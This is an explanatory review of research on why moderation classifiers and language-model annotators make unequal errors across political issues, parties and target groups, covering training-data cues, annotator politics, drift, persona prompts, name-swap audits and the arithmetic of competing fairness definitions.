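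### Do contested issues attract this kind of language?

Posts about abortion should be harder to classify than posts about road repairs, because they more often contain language known to cause errors. People angry about an injustice write angry posts that attack nobody's identity. Opposing camps quote each other and often support their own side by insulting the other.

Direct evidence is more limited. The best of it is that tone and stance were moderately correlated in the survey answers about Trump but unrelated in the tweets about Kavanaugh, where almost everyone was angry. But these are only two collections, and they contain different kinds of text, so the difference may not come from the issue.

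Alipour and colleagues found that trolling made up nearly 10% of disputed comments on Reddit but only 5% of undisputed ones. Breaches of formatting rules were mostly undisputed. Judging whether someone is trolling requires guessing their intent, so the finding supports the idea that ambiguous behaviour is harder to moderate. It is weaker evidence about political issues, because the sample included few calmer subreddits for comparison.

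Some of their results suggest the opposite. Among disputed comments, the Llama model matched the human moderators' decisions more often when the comment was about politics, finance or current events. Disputes over hate speech were also less common in political subreddits. This doesn't show that the posts there were clearer, because moderators in those subreddits rarely challenged bots that removed comments for containing words such as "idiot".

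Heated language isn't always the hardest to classify. *Benchmarking System One Models* reports GPT-5.2's published accuracy on 27 kinds of subreddit rule, in a test where approving every comment would score 50%. GPT-5.2 did best on rules about civility, at 69%. It scored 53% on rules against hate speech, too close to 50% to distinguish from chance on 72 pairs of comments. It did even worse on rules against reposts, which a model can't enforce without knowing what others have already posted.

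None of these researchers measured how often sarcasm, quotation and attacks on rivals occur in posts on different issues and compared accuracy between those issues. Annotators could mark these features in posts about abortion and taxation, and researchers could then use Pfohl and colleagues' reweighting method to measure how much of the accuracy gap the features explain.

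## How do training data and annotators create the gaps?

A trained classifier may do worse on one issue than on another because of its training data, even when people write about both equally plainly. The developer may have collected posts in a way that ties an issue to a label, found too few posts on some issues, hired annotators whose politics affected their judgment, or collected the posts too long ago.

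### When an issue becomes a cue for the label

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 posts about immigration, 800 of them toxic, and 1,000 about taxation, 200 of them toxic. A classifier that fits these posts well will combine two kinds of evidence:

odds that a post is toxic = odds for its issue in the training data × how many times more common its wording is in toxic posts than in harmless ones

The odds are 4 to 1 on immigration and 1 to 4 on taxation. The wording of "Here we go again" is probably about as common in toxic posts as in harmless ones, so the classifier has only the issue to go on. The table gives its estimated probability that a post is toxic:

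| Wording of the post | Immigration | Taxation |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as common in harmless posts | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Equally common in both | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Three times as common in toxic posts | 0.92 | 0.43 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a mildly friendly post about immigration and misses a mildly hostile one about taxation. It therefore has a high false positive rate on immigration and a high false negative rate on taxation.

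If 80% of immigration posts on the platform are toxic, relying on the issue makes the classifier more accurate overall. But training sets rarely match the platform. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that at most 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample would contain very little abuse, so developers often search for posts on subjects that attract it. If the true share is 3% on both issues, the probability for "Here we go again" should be 0.03 on both.

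Researchers at Jigsaw found that an early toxicity classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to the training data, 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, which implies that roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic.

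They tested the explanation by adding 4,620 Wikipedia passages, nearly all harmless, that contained the overrepresented words. For comparison, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages added. On template sentences about many identity groups, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the chosen passages but fell to 0.946 with the random ones. The differences are small, but they suggest that the balance of labels around those words mattered and that extra text alone didn't help.

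The same thing happens with words that name no group. Wiegand and colleagues examined a widely used collection of 16,165 tweets gathered with search terms. Many of the tweets discussed whether women should be football commentators, often in sexist terms, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most associated with abuse. They trained a classifier on this collection and gave it 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but at most 5% were, so it must have flagged at least two-thirds of the harmless ones.

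Ordinary testing had hidden this because the test tweets came from the same collection as the training data. The classifier's F1 score on those tweets was 80.5 out of 100, and it dropped to 74.7 when the researchers deleted 25 topic words. In another collection, nearly 80% of the mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, although only 14% of all posts were abusive.

A classifier can also learn to recognise authors. In the football collection, one account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could score well by learning the style and favourite subjects of those accounts.

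A classifier can also learn to treat an author's political side as a sign that a post is about a particular issue. In *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology*, Guo, Hwa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to find tweets about immigration and gun control, using posts by people who followed only Hillary Clinton or only Donald Trump. For about three-quarters of the 63 keywords that experts had suggested, one side used the keyword significantly more than the other. Clinton's followers favoured "undocumented immigrant", for example, and Trump's favoured "illegal alien".

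The researchers used these keywords to pick the training tweets. With all the gun control keywords, 83% of the tweets that a BERT classifier ranked highest were relevant. The share fell to 59% with only the keywords that Trump's followers favoured. It was 79% with only those that Clinton's followers favoured, but the results overrepresented her followers' tweets more than they did with the full list. People checked 100 tweets per classifier, so each share could be off by 7 to 10 points.

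### Too few posts, or unusual ones

A classifier learns to recognize hostility toward a group from examples. If its training data contains only 50 attacks on a group, most of the nicknames, stereotypes and jokes that people use against that group will be missing, and the classifier must rely on what attacks on that group share with attacks on others.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained BERT on a public hate speech dataset and scored it separately on 15 target groups. They also measured word overlap, the share of the words most often used against a group that were also among the most frequent in the rest of the data. The table gives nine of the groups:

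| Target group | Training posts | Word overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 65% | 73% |
| Black people | 1,580 | 79% | 81% |
| Jews | 891 | 70% | 83% |
| Immigrants | 545 | 58% | 66% |
| South Asians | 274 | 51% | 86% |
| Gay men | 217 | 43% | 43% |
| Black women | 144 | 45% | 41% |
| East Asians | 144 | 47% | 74% |
| Hispanic people | 57 | 15% | 60% |

The paper's text gives 85% for South Asians. Some groups had as few as 25 test posts, where a score of 43% could be off by 19 points either way. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the 43-point gap between South Asians and gay men.

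Shah and colleagues trained the classifier with increasing numbers of posts about Black people, the only group they tested this way, and its accuracy on that group rose. Their other results show that the number of training posts can't be the whole explanation. The classifier had 144 training posts about Black women and 144 about East Asians, but its accuracy on the two groups differed by 33 points. It had six times as many posts about women as about South Asians and was still 13 points less accurate on women.

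Shah and colleagues suggest that style also matters, because a classifier can reuse what it learned elsewhere when people attack a group in familiar words. Across the 15 groups, accuracy has a correlation of 0.50 with word overlap and 0.36 with the number of training posts, but with so few groups, neither is clearly different from zero. Word overlap also does not explain the high score on South Asians.

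Accuracies of 41% and 43% are below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. This may be because most posts in those slices were hateful and the classifier tended to label unfamiliar attacks as harmless.

The groups with the worst results also changed when the researchers switched datasets. On HateXplain, BERT did worst on posts about Africans (54%) and Jews (57%), although it had done relatively well on posts about Black people and Jews in the first dataset. This suggests that the gaps depend largely on how a dataset covers each group, and that hatred of a particular group isn't inherently hard to detect.

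### When annotators bring their politics

Annotators often disagree about what counts as hateful, and their politics explain part of the disagreement. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with American participants. In the first, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African-American English, and five contained swearing that attacked nobody's identity. In the second, which is closer to how developers usually collect labels, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six people rating each post.

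In the first study, more conservative participants rated the prejudiced posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.44). The link was stronger for people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.57). Conservatives also found the swearing somewhat more offensive (0.17).

The results for posts in African-American English were much weaker. Conservatives rated these posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The second study found a clearer tendency in the same direction. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts.

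Annotators' political views affect a classifier through the labels they assign. Suppose liberal annotators call a certain post toxic 90% of the time and conservative annotators do so 60% of the time. If three annotators vote on the label, the majority would call the post toxic 97% of the time when all three are liberal and 65% of the time when all three are conservative. A classifier trained on the conservatives' labels would flag fewer such posts than one trained on the liberals' labels. If the same annotators also labelled the test set, the classifier would look accurate because its errors would match theirs.

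*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) tested whether political differences among annotators carry over to models trained on their labels. Republican, Democratic and independent annotators looked for supportive "hope speech" in users' responses to news about LGBTQ+ people, and the researchers trained separate models on each group's labels. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators had, but the political differences remained.

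*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that annotators further to the right labelled slightly more posts about a US election as hate speech, so conservative annotators aren't always more lenient. The effect of annotators' politics on a classifier therefore depends on the content they label.

Accuracy can also differ between political sides when annotators don't favour their own side. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) told 468 American crowd workers that a website was banning all political content and asked them to judge whether tweets were political. The tweets came from accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had targeted liberals, targeted conservatives or posed as news outlets. Two researchers supplied the gold labels.

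Workers correctly classified 69% to 73% of the tweets aimed at liberals and 83% to 84% of those aimed at conservatives. The ranges cover two versions of the task, one asking whether a tweet was political and one applying Twitter's own policy. The workers' party affiliation made no significant difference.

The published totals suggest an explanation. By the researchers' labels, only about one in eight tweets aimed at liberals was political, compared with half of those aimed at conservatives. Even if workers had missed every political tweet aimed at liberals, those misses would be less than half of their errors on that group, so most of the errors must have been nonpolitical tweets that workers labeled political. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to treat the topics of those tweets as political.

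Thebault-Spieker and colleagues also grouped workers into small teams and counted a tweet as political if anyone on the team said so. Politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of being right. This result is hard to rely on because the published recall fell from about 0.7 for individuals to about 0.4 for teams, although accepting a single vote should find more political tweets. The exclusions listed in the paper would also leave 281 participants instead of 468.

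#### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now use language models to label posts, and a party's name can affect the models' labels too. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an earlier experiment in which ten people judged whether 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos were positive or negative about immigration. The experimenters had replaced the real party names with randomly assigned ones. For example, in "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", they changed "We" to "We Greens" or another party.

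The human annotators rated statements more positively when the Greens' name was attached and more negatively when the name of the far-right Freedom Party was attached. The names of the two centrist parties had no significant effect. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. The Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 14 points, the centre-left party's name raised it by 7, and the Freedom Party's name lowered it by 16.

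The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method. Under the method that matches the original study, the Greens' name has a 46-point effect on the models, about twice the 22-point effect on people.

The party names also changed how often the models agreed with human annotators. GPT-4o's agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68 on statements with the centre-left party's name but 0.37 on those with the Freedom Party's name. A researcher using GPT-4o to compare the two parties would get less reliable labels for the Freedom Party.

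### When language and events move on

A classifier keeps using the associations in its training data after they stop being true. Suppose 20% of the abortion posts in the training data were toxic. The classifier will treat the subject as mild evidence that a post is harmless. If a court ruling then raises the toxic share to 50%, the classifier will miss toxic posts that a newly trained one would catch. Its accuracy on posts about taxation might not change.

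Events also bring new names, slogans and places. *A longitudinal study of topic classification on Twitter* (2022) measured the effect on ten topics, including epidemics, natural disasters and social issues, using more than 800 million English tweets from 2013 and 2014. It used hashtags as labels, so #ebola marked a tweet as being about epidemics. Only hashtags that people started using after the training period counted as labels in the test data, so a classifier that had merely memorised the old hashtags would fail.

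The study scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which is high when on-topic tweets rank above the others. This score fell by roughly 35% between 50 and 350 days after training. The study reports the decline only as an average over the ten topics, so it doesn't show which topics' classifiers declined fastest.

These details suggest why classifiers would become outdated faster on some topics than on others. Three spellings of St Louis were among the locations most strongly linked to social issues, because of the 2014 protests near the city over the police killing of Michael Brown. A classifier that relied on those locations would be less useful once protests moved elsewhere, whereas tennis vocabulary changes little from year to year.

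One classifier had an average precision of 0.98 on the Iran nuclear deal but only 0.16 on LGBT issues, where a random ranking would score about 0.1. The LGBT topic had the fewest relevant training tweets, 1,344. But the Iran topic had only 6,077, compared with 155,121 for celebrity deaths, so the amount of data again explains only part of the difference.

These were simple word-based classifiers, and newer models handle unfamiliar wording better. They can still perform poorly on new subjects, as Chatterjee and Bauer's classifiers did on tweets about Donald Trump. Accuracy can also shift when a company updates its model, as it did for GPT-3.5 on Reddit.

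### How an auditor could tell the causes apart

Suppose an auditor finds that a classifier wrongly flags 12% of harmless posts about abortion but only 3% of those about taxation. Each possible cause predicts a different result in a simple test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' politics | Annotators of mixed politics relabel the posts without seeing the old labels | The gap shrinks when scored against the new labels |
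| Drift | Score the posts month by month | The gap is absent in posts from the training period and grows afterwards |
| The issue as a cue | Swap the issue in otherwise identical sentences | The score changes with the issue |
| Too little data | Retrain on a quarter, half and all of the abortion posts | Accuracy on abortion is still rising when all the posts are in use |

The relabelling should come first because the other tests depend on accurate gold labels. It should cover a random sample of posts on both issues, since rechecking only the classifier's errors would overstate its accuracy. The new annotators should not see the name or party of each post's author.

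The auditor should also separately score the posts that annotators agreed on. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that classifiers trained on HateXplain were more than 22 points less accurate on posts that annotators disagreed on. If the abortion slice contains more of these posts than the taxation slice, that alone could produce an accuracy gap. But agreement doesn't prove the labels are neutral, because annotators who share politics will often agree.

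If the gap remains under the new labels, the auditor can check whether it already exists in posts from the training period that weren't used for training. If it does, drift can't be the cause. If it appeared later, retraining on recent posts should shrink it.

Swapping one term for another can change a score substantially. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives an example in which "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 for toxicity and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. At the common threshold of 0.7, a platform would flag only the first sentence. For the abortion example, the auditor could write pairs such as "I'm tired of arguing about abortion" and "I'm tired of arguing about taxes".

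A difference in scores shows that the classifier uses the issue as a cue, but not why. The developer may have searched for hostile abortion posts, or the original annotators may have judged abortion posts too harshly. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing, for each issue, the share of training posts labeled toxic under the old and new labels.

The retraining test needs a comparison because abortion posts may be harder to learn from. The auditor can reduce the taxation posts to the number of abortion posts and retrain the classifier. If accuracy on taxation falls to the level for abortion, the amount of data explains the gap. If it stays well above that level, the cause is more likely to be the language of the abortion posts, as with the posts about Black women and East Asians, which numbered 144 each.

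An auditor of a commercial service usually can't see the training data or retrain the model. The relabelling and swapping tests need only the service's outputs, while the dating test also requires knowing roughly when the company trained the model. Without retraining, the auditor can't tell whether the service misclassifies posts about abortion because its training data included too few of them or because they are hard to classify even with plenty of examples.

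## Do the political leanings of language models change how they classify?

Unlabelled training text can make a classifier's accuracy uneven, as labelled posts can. Most classifiers start from a language model that developers have already trained on a huge amount of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining, and some of that text is political.

### Pretraining one model on left-wing and right-wing text

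Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) tested whether the politics of the pretraining text affects classification. They made four new versions of RoBERTa by continuing its pretraining on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They removed text that a hate speech classifier had flagged, so that any effect would come from ordinary political writing. They then trained the original and the new versions on the same labelled examples, once to detect hate speech and once to detect misinformation.

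The researchers used the Political Compass Test to check whether the extra text had changed the model's leaning. This questionnaire of 62 statements gives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small.

The table gives scores out of 100. The overall rows give balanced accuracy, and the other rows give scores on hate speech aimed at particular groups.

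| Test | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hate speech | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Against Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Against LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Against Latinx people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Against Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Against white people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Against men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
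| All misinformation | 88.6 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 |

Overall accuracy on hate speech was almost the same for all four versions, and the original scored 88.7. Within a target group, the best and worst versions differed by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Both left-leaning versions did better than both right-leaning ones on hate against Black, LGBTQ+ and Latinx people, and both right-leaning versions did slightly better on hate against white people. Feng and colleagues also report that right-leaning versions tended to do better on hate against men, but the best and worst scores there both came from right-leaning versions.

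These shifts are smaller than the differences between target groups. Each version scored 4 to 6 points higher on its best group than on its worst, whatever text it was trained on. The paper gives no margins of error for the groups, so the pattern across several groups is better evidence than any single difference.

The left-leaning versions were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from left-leaning outlets such as CNN, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices, which both right-leaning versions caught. But some outlets probably had very few test items, because the left-news version's scores on the five right-leaning outlets all match fractions with small denominators, such as 26/27 for *National Review* and 14/17 for the *Washington Times*.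 With 17 items, one more mistake would lower the score by about 6 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues also combined the differently pretrained versions into a single classifier. It scored 90.2 on hate speech, compared with 88.8 for the best single version, and 90.9 on misinformation, compared with 88.6. They attribute the gains to the range of political perspectives. However, combining classifiers often improves accuracy even when they differ only by chance. They report comparisons only with single versions, so a combination of four politically similar versions might have done as well.

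### Opinions, labels and errors

Arguments about political bias in language models often run together three different claims:

- A model states political opinions. Asked whether the rich should pay more tax, for example, it usually agrees.
- Its labels shift with politics. It gives a sentence a different label when somebody replaces one party's name with another's.
- Its errors favour one side. It wrongly flags more harmless posts by conservatives than by liberals, or misses more attacks on conservatives.

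A model can give left-wing answers to a questionnaire and still classify both sides' posts equally well. Its errors can favour one side for reasons unrelated to its political leaning. Chatterjee and Bauer's best classifier on tweets about Donald Trump labelled half of the pro-Trump tweets as anti-Trump but hardly ever made the reverse mistake. It was trained without labelled tweets about Trump, which could explain its errors regardless of its leaning.

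There is good evidence that larger models tend to state left-libertarian opinions, but the size of the leaning depends on how they are tested. Debevc and colleagues gave each of their eight open models 300 variations of the Political Compass Test, changing the wording, option order and language. Changing the language alone often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The smallest model appeared centrist only because its answers pointed in no consistent direction.

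Language models can also show a political leaning when nobody asks for an opinion. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts by far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts by social-democratic parties. Training the models to follow instructions changed the results little, so the difference probably comes from pretraining. Lerner and Yvon also linked higher perplexity to worse translations, so it could plausibly affect classification too, but they didn't test this.

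### Giving a model a partisan persona

Researchers can change a model's apparent politics without retraining it by telling it to play a character. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented characters, or personas. For each model, they picked 400 personas with extreme results and had the model classify the same texts while playing each one.

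Personas barely changed the overall accuracy of the three models that classified text. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, went from 80.8% without a persona to 81.3% on average with one. The mix of errors changed more. This table shows Llama 3.1 70B's results on 10,000 texts, with error rates calculated from the published precision, recall and share of texts flagged:

| | Left-libertarian personas | Right-authoritarian personas |
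|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 79% |
| Hateful texts missed | 17% | 26% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 24% | 20% |

Civelli and colleagues then tested the models on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Annotators had labelled all of the posts hateful, so every post that a model didn't flag was a miss. The table gives the share of posts that two of the models flagged:

| Group attacked | Llama 8B, left personas | Llama 8B, right personas | Llama 70B, left personas | Llama 70B, right personas |
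|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 55% | 42% | 65% | 49% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% |
| Conservatives | 56% | 42% | 54% | 62% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |

With left-wing personas, the smaller model flagged more attacks regardless of target. The larger model caught more attacks on its persona's own side, by 8 to 20 points. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern with mostly smaller gaps. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, but they note that they can't separate size from other differences because they compared three models from two families.

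Personas changed classifications much more for political content than for hate speech in general. When Llama 70B was given personas from different corners of the political compass, chance-corrected agreement between them was 0.84 on the general hate speech collection and 0.41 on attacks on political groups. This may help explain why Debevc and colleagues found that political personas changed hate speech scores only modestly, since their test covered groups such as women and Muslims rather than political parties.

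The study shows that a prompt can make a classifier partisan, but it provides less evidence about classifiers that haven't been told to be partisan. The personas were deliberately extreme. The results for attacks on political groups compare only left-wing and right-wing personas, so they don't show which side the models resemble without a persona. Because that collection contained no harmless posts, it can't show whether a right-wing persona would also wrongly flag ordinary criticism of Republicans.

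### Swapping names in identical sentences

Another way to isolate the effect of politics is to change only the name in a sentence. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, asked models whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral toward a named politician. They used 450 sentences from European news, split evenly between the three labels, and excluded sentences that could describe only one person, such as a reference to the head of the International Monetary Fund.

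They then inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each sentence and repeated the test with seven models in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million labels. One sentence described a politician who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". A consistent classifier would give it the same label whoever the politician was.

No model was fully consistent. The models gave more positive labels when the politician was from the left or centre, and more negative ones when the politician was from the right or far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. It was also stronger in larger models, although they were generally more accurate.

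Average sentiment scores for individual politicians included −0.23 for Donald Trump, −0.28 for the French far-right leader Marine Le Pen and +0.12 for Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand. If a negative label counts as −1 and a positive label as +1, a drop of 0.23 is equivalent to moving 23 of every 100 sentences down one step, such as from neutral to negative. Adolf Hitler had the lowest score the paper reports, −0.81, so some of these shifts reflect judgments that nearly everyone shares.

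To check whether politics was the cause, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with an invented person of the same sex, birth year and country. The political pattern largely disappeared, and scores for the invented names ranged from −0.06 to +0.04. Some bias remained, since invented women scored slightly higher than invented men, and names such as Vladimir were common among the lowest scores.

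These shifts are errors in the experiment because the correct label for each sentence stayed the same whichever name it contained. On real news, relying on the name might raise overall accuracy, just as relying on the issue can when most posts about it share a label. But a classifier that relies on reputation may miss praise for unpopular politicians and criticism of popular ones.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers attached Austrian party names to statements about immigration and found that the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17 points more likely. That matches the party's real position on immigration, so the models may have been using what they had learned about the party to interpret a vague sentence. The researchers ran each model ten times, and the Llama models gave almost identical labels every time, so a majority vote across runs would not remove the bias.

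Name swapping also has a practical limit, because a post's content can reveal who wrote it. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) presents posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties under each leader's name in turn. A simple keyword rule flagged 46% of the 7,299 posts as implausible under at least one of the names. If a model's label changes on such a post, the contradiction between name and content could be the cause.

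### Models without personas

Tests of models that weren't told to take a side suggest that the effects are limited but real. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examined how the tone of a news article affects whether readers see it as left-wing or right-wing. On strongly partisan topics, tone shifted people's and models' judgments in the same direction. On elections and campaigns, however, tone affected the judgments of GPT and Llama models (estimated effects of 0.034 and 0.056) but had no statistically significant effect on people's (0.016). Further training on human labels reduced the effect for the GPT model to 0.009. The problem was specific to that topic and doesn't by itself favour either side.

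*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used language models in four set-ups to label comments on German political parties' TikTok videos as anti-immigrant or not. All four set-ups labelled a larger share of comments anti-immigrant under videos by the centre-right CDU/CSU (25% to 38%) than under those by the far-right AfD (22% to 30%), a difference that a left-wing leaning in the models would not obviously predict. Human annotators, who labelled 5,000 of the comments, found similar rates for every party, between 19% and 26%.

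The paper suggests that CDU/CSU videos often concern migration policy and attract comments about it from both supporters and critics. If so, the models may have been reacting to the issue more than to the party, like a classifier that learns to treat mentions of immigration as a sign of toxicity. Still, a researcher who used the models' labels would conclude that the CDU/CSU attracted more hostility to immigrants than the AfD, and the human labels don't support that conclusion.

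### Do the errors favour one side?

The evidence clearly shows that many models state political opinions and that their labels can shift with politics. The evidence that an ordinary classifier's errors favour one side is much weaker. Labels that depend on a party's name are unreliable, but showing that they disadvantage a party requires correct labels and a comparison of both false positives and false negatives. On some tasks, the main errors don't obviously favour anyone. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly erred by labelling too many news articles "centre".

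The most direct test is by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They took 5,000 comments that human annotators had judged harmless and added a short introduction linking each one to a discussion of politics, the workplace, Democrats or Republicans. Every comment flagged as toxic was therefore a false positive. The table shows how many percentage points each introduction added to the false positive rate, compared with a neutral introduction:

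| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Workplace | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.54 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

All three models flagged more harmless comments with the Republican introduction than with the Democratic one. The difference is small, at 16 extra wrongful flags per 10,000 harmless comments for GPT-4 Turbo, 78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 88 for Llama. The standard errors on the individual figures range from 0.06 to 0.30 percentage points, so the gap for GPT-4 Turbo is barely distinguishable from chance. Wang and colleagues also used only one template for the introductions, and all three models are now old.

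A higher false positive rate in discussions of Republicans could also mean that the classifier wrongly flags either Republicans or their critics more often, depending on which group writes most of the comments there.

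## When do unequal errors make moderation unfair?

A wrongful removal harms the post's author, and missed abuse harms the people it attacks. Whether a gap in error rates is unfair, and to whom, therefore depends on who wrote the posts and whom they were about.

### Who pays for each kind of error

When a platform lets a classifier remove posts without human review, the threshold the platform sets determines how much harm falls on users whose harmless posts are removed and how much on the targets of hateful posts that stay up. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on one day in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. None of the classifiers they tested had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1 found most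 of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a large number of harmless ones.

Much of this is because hateful tweets are rare, and precision falls with the base rate. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a classifier that misses 20% of them and flags 4.4% of harmless ones would flag about 19 harmless tweets for every hateful one.

Five months after they were posted, 80% of hateful tweets were still on Twitter, including several that called for mass violence, so their targets bore most of the harm. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than comparable neutral tweets, but for hateful tweets the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Tonneau and colleagues found no sizable difference between languages in how often hateful tweets disappeared. Equal error rates are therefore not enough for fairness, since a platform can have them while failing to protect users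 in any language.

The same people can be both silenced more and protected less, as the audit of commercial services showed for LGBTQ+ people, but an auditor has to measure the two problems separately. The auditor compares false positive rates between groups of authors to learn whether a platform silences one community more than another, and false negative rates between target groups to learn whether it protects one community less. A false negative rate for a group of *authors* instead measures how often its members get away with breaking the rules.

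### Three definitions of equal treatment

Suppose a platform wants to treat posts by two groups of authors equally. It could aim for any of these:

- Equal false positive rates: a harmless post has the same chance of being flagged whichever group its author belongs to.
- Equal false negative rates: a hateful post has the same chance of slipping through.
- Equal precision: a flagged post has the same chance of really being hateful.

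Someone who writes a harmless post has most reason to care about equal false positive rates. Equal precision matters to the moderators who act on the flags. If 90% of flags on one group's posts are right but only 60% of those on the other's are, a moderator who treats all flags alike will punish members of the second group on weaker evidence.

These definitions became prominent through a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings could both be true, and that one followed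 from the other because the recorded reoffending rates differed (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white).

### Why the definitions conflict

The same arithmetic applies to posts. In this example, a classifier has 80% precision and misses 20% of hateful posts in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hateful posts | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Hateful posts flagged | 80 | 240 |
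| Harmless posts flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 900 = 2.2% | 60 of 700 = 8.6% |

The classifier correctly flags three times as many posts in group B, so to keep the same precision it must also wrongly flag three times as many. Group B has fewer harmless posts to share those errors. Its harmless posts are therefore nearly four times as likely to be flagged. Chouldechova's general formula, with *b* for the base rate, is:

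false positive rate = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same for both groups, only *b* can differ, and the false positive rate must differ with it. To remove that gap, the platform has to give up one of the other two equalities. The table keeps group A as it was and shows the options for group B:

| What the platform equalises | Group B: hateful posts missed | Group B: harmless posts flagged | Group B: precision |
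|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negative rate | 20% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 79% | 2.2% | 80% |
| Both error rates | 20% | 2.2% | 94% |

The second option is a poor choice because the platform could reach it by randomly ignoring about three of every four flags on group B's posts, which would spare harmless authors but leave up most of the hate. The third requires a classifier that is better than the one in the first row at separating hateful from harmless posts in group B.

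Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for classifiers that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the posts scored 0.7 are hateful. The average score of hateful posts should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of harmless posts.

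The reason these clash takes only a few lines. Call the average score of hateful posts *x* and that of harmless posts *y*. The average over the whole group is *b* × *x* + (1 − *b*) × *y*, and calibration makes this average equal to the base rate *b*. Rearranging gives:

(1 − *b*) × *y* = *b* × (1 − *x*)

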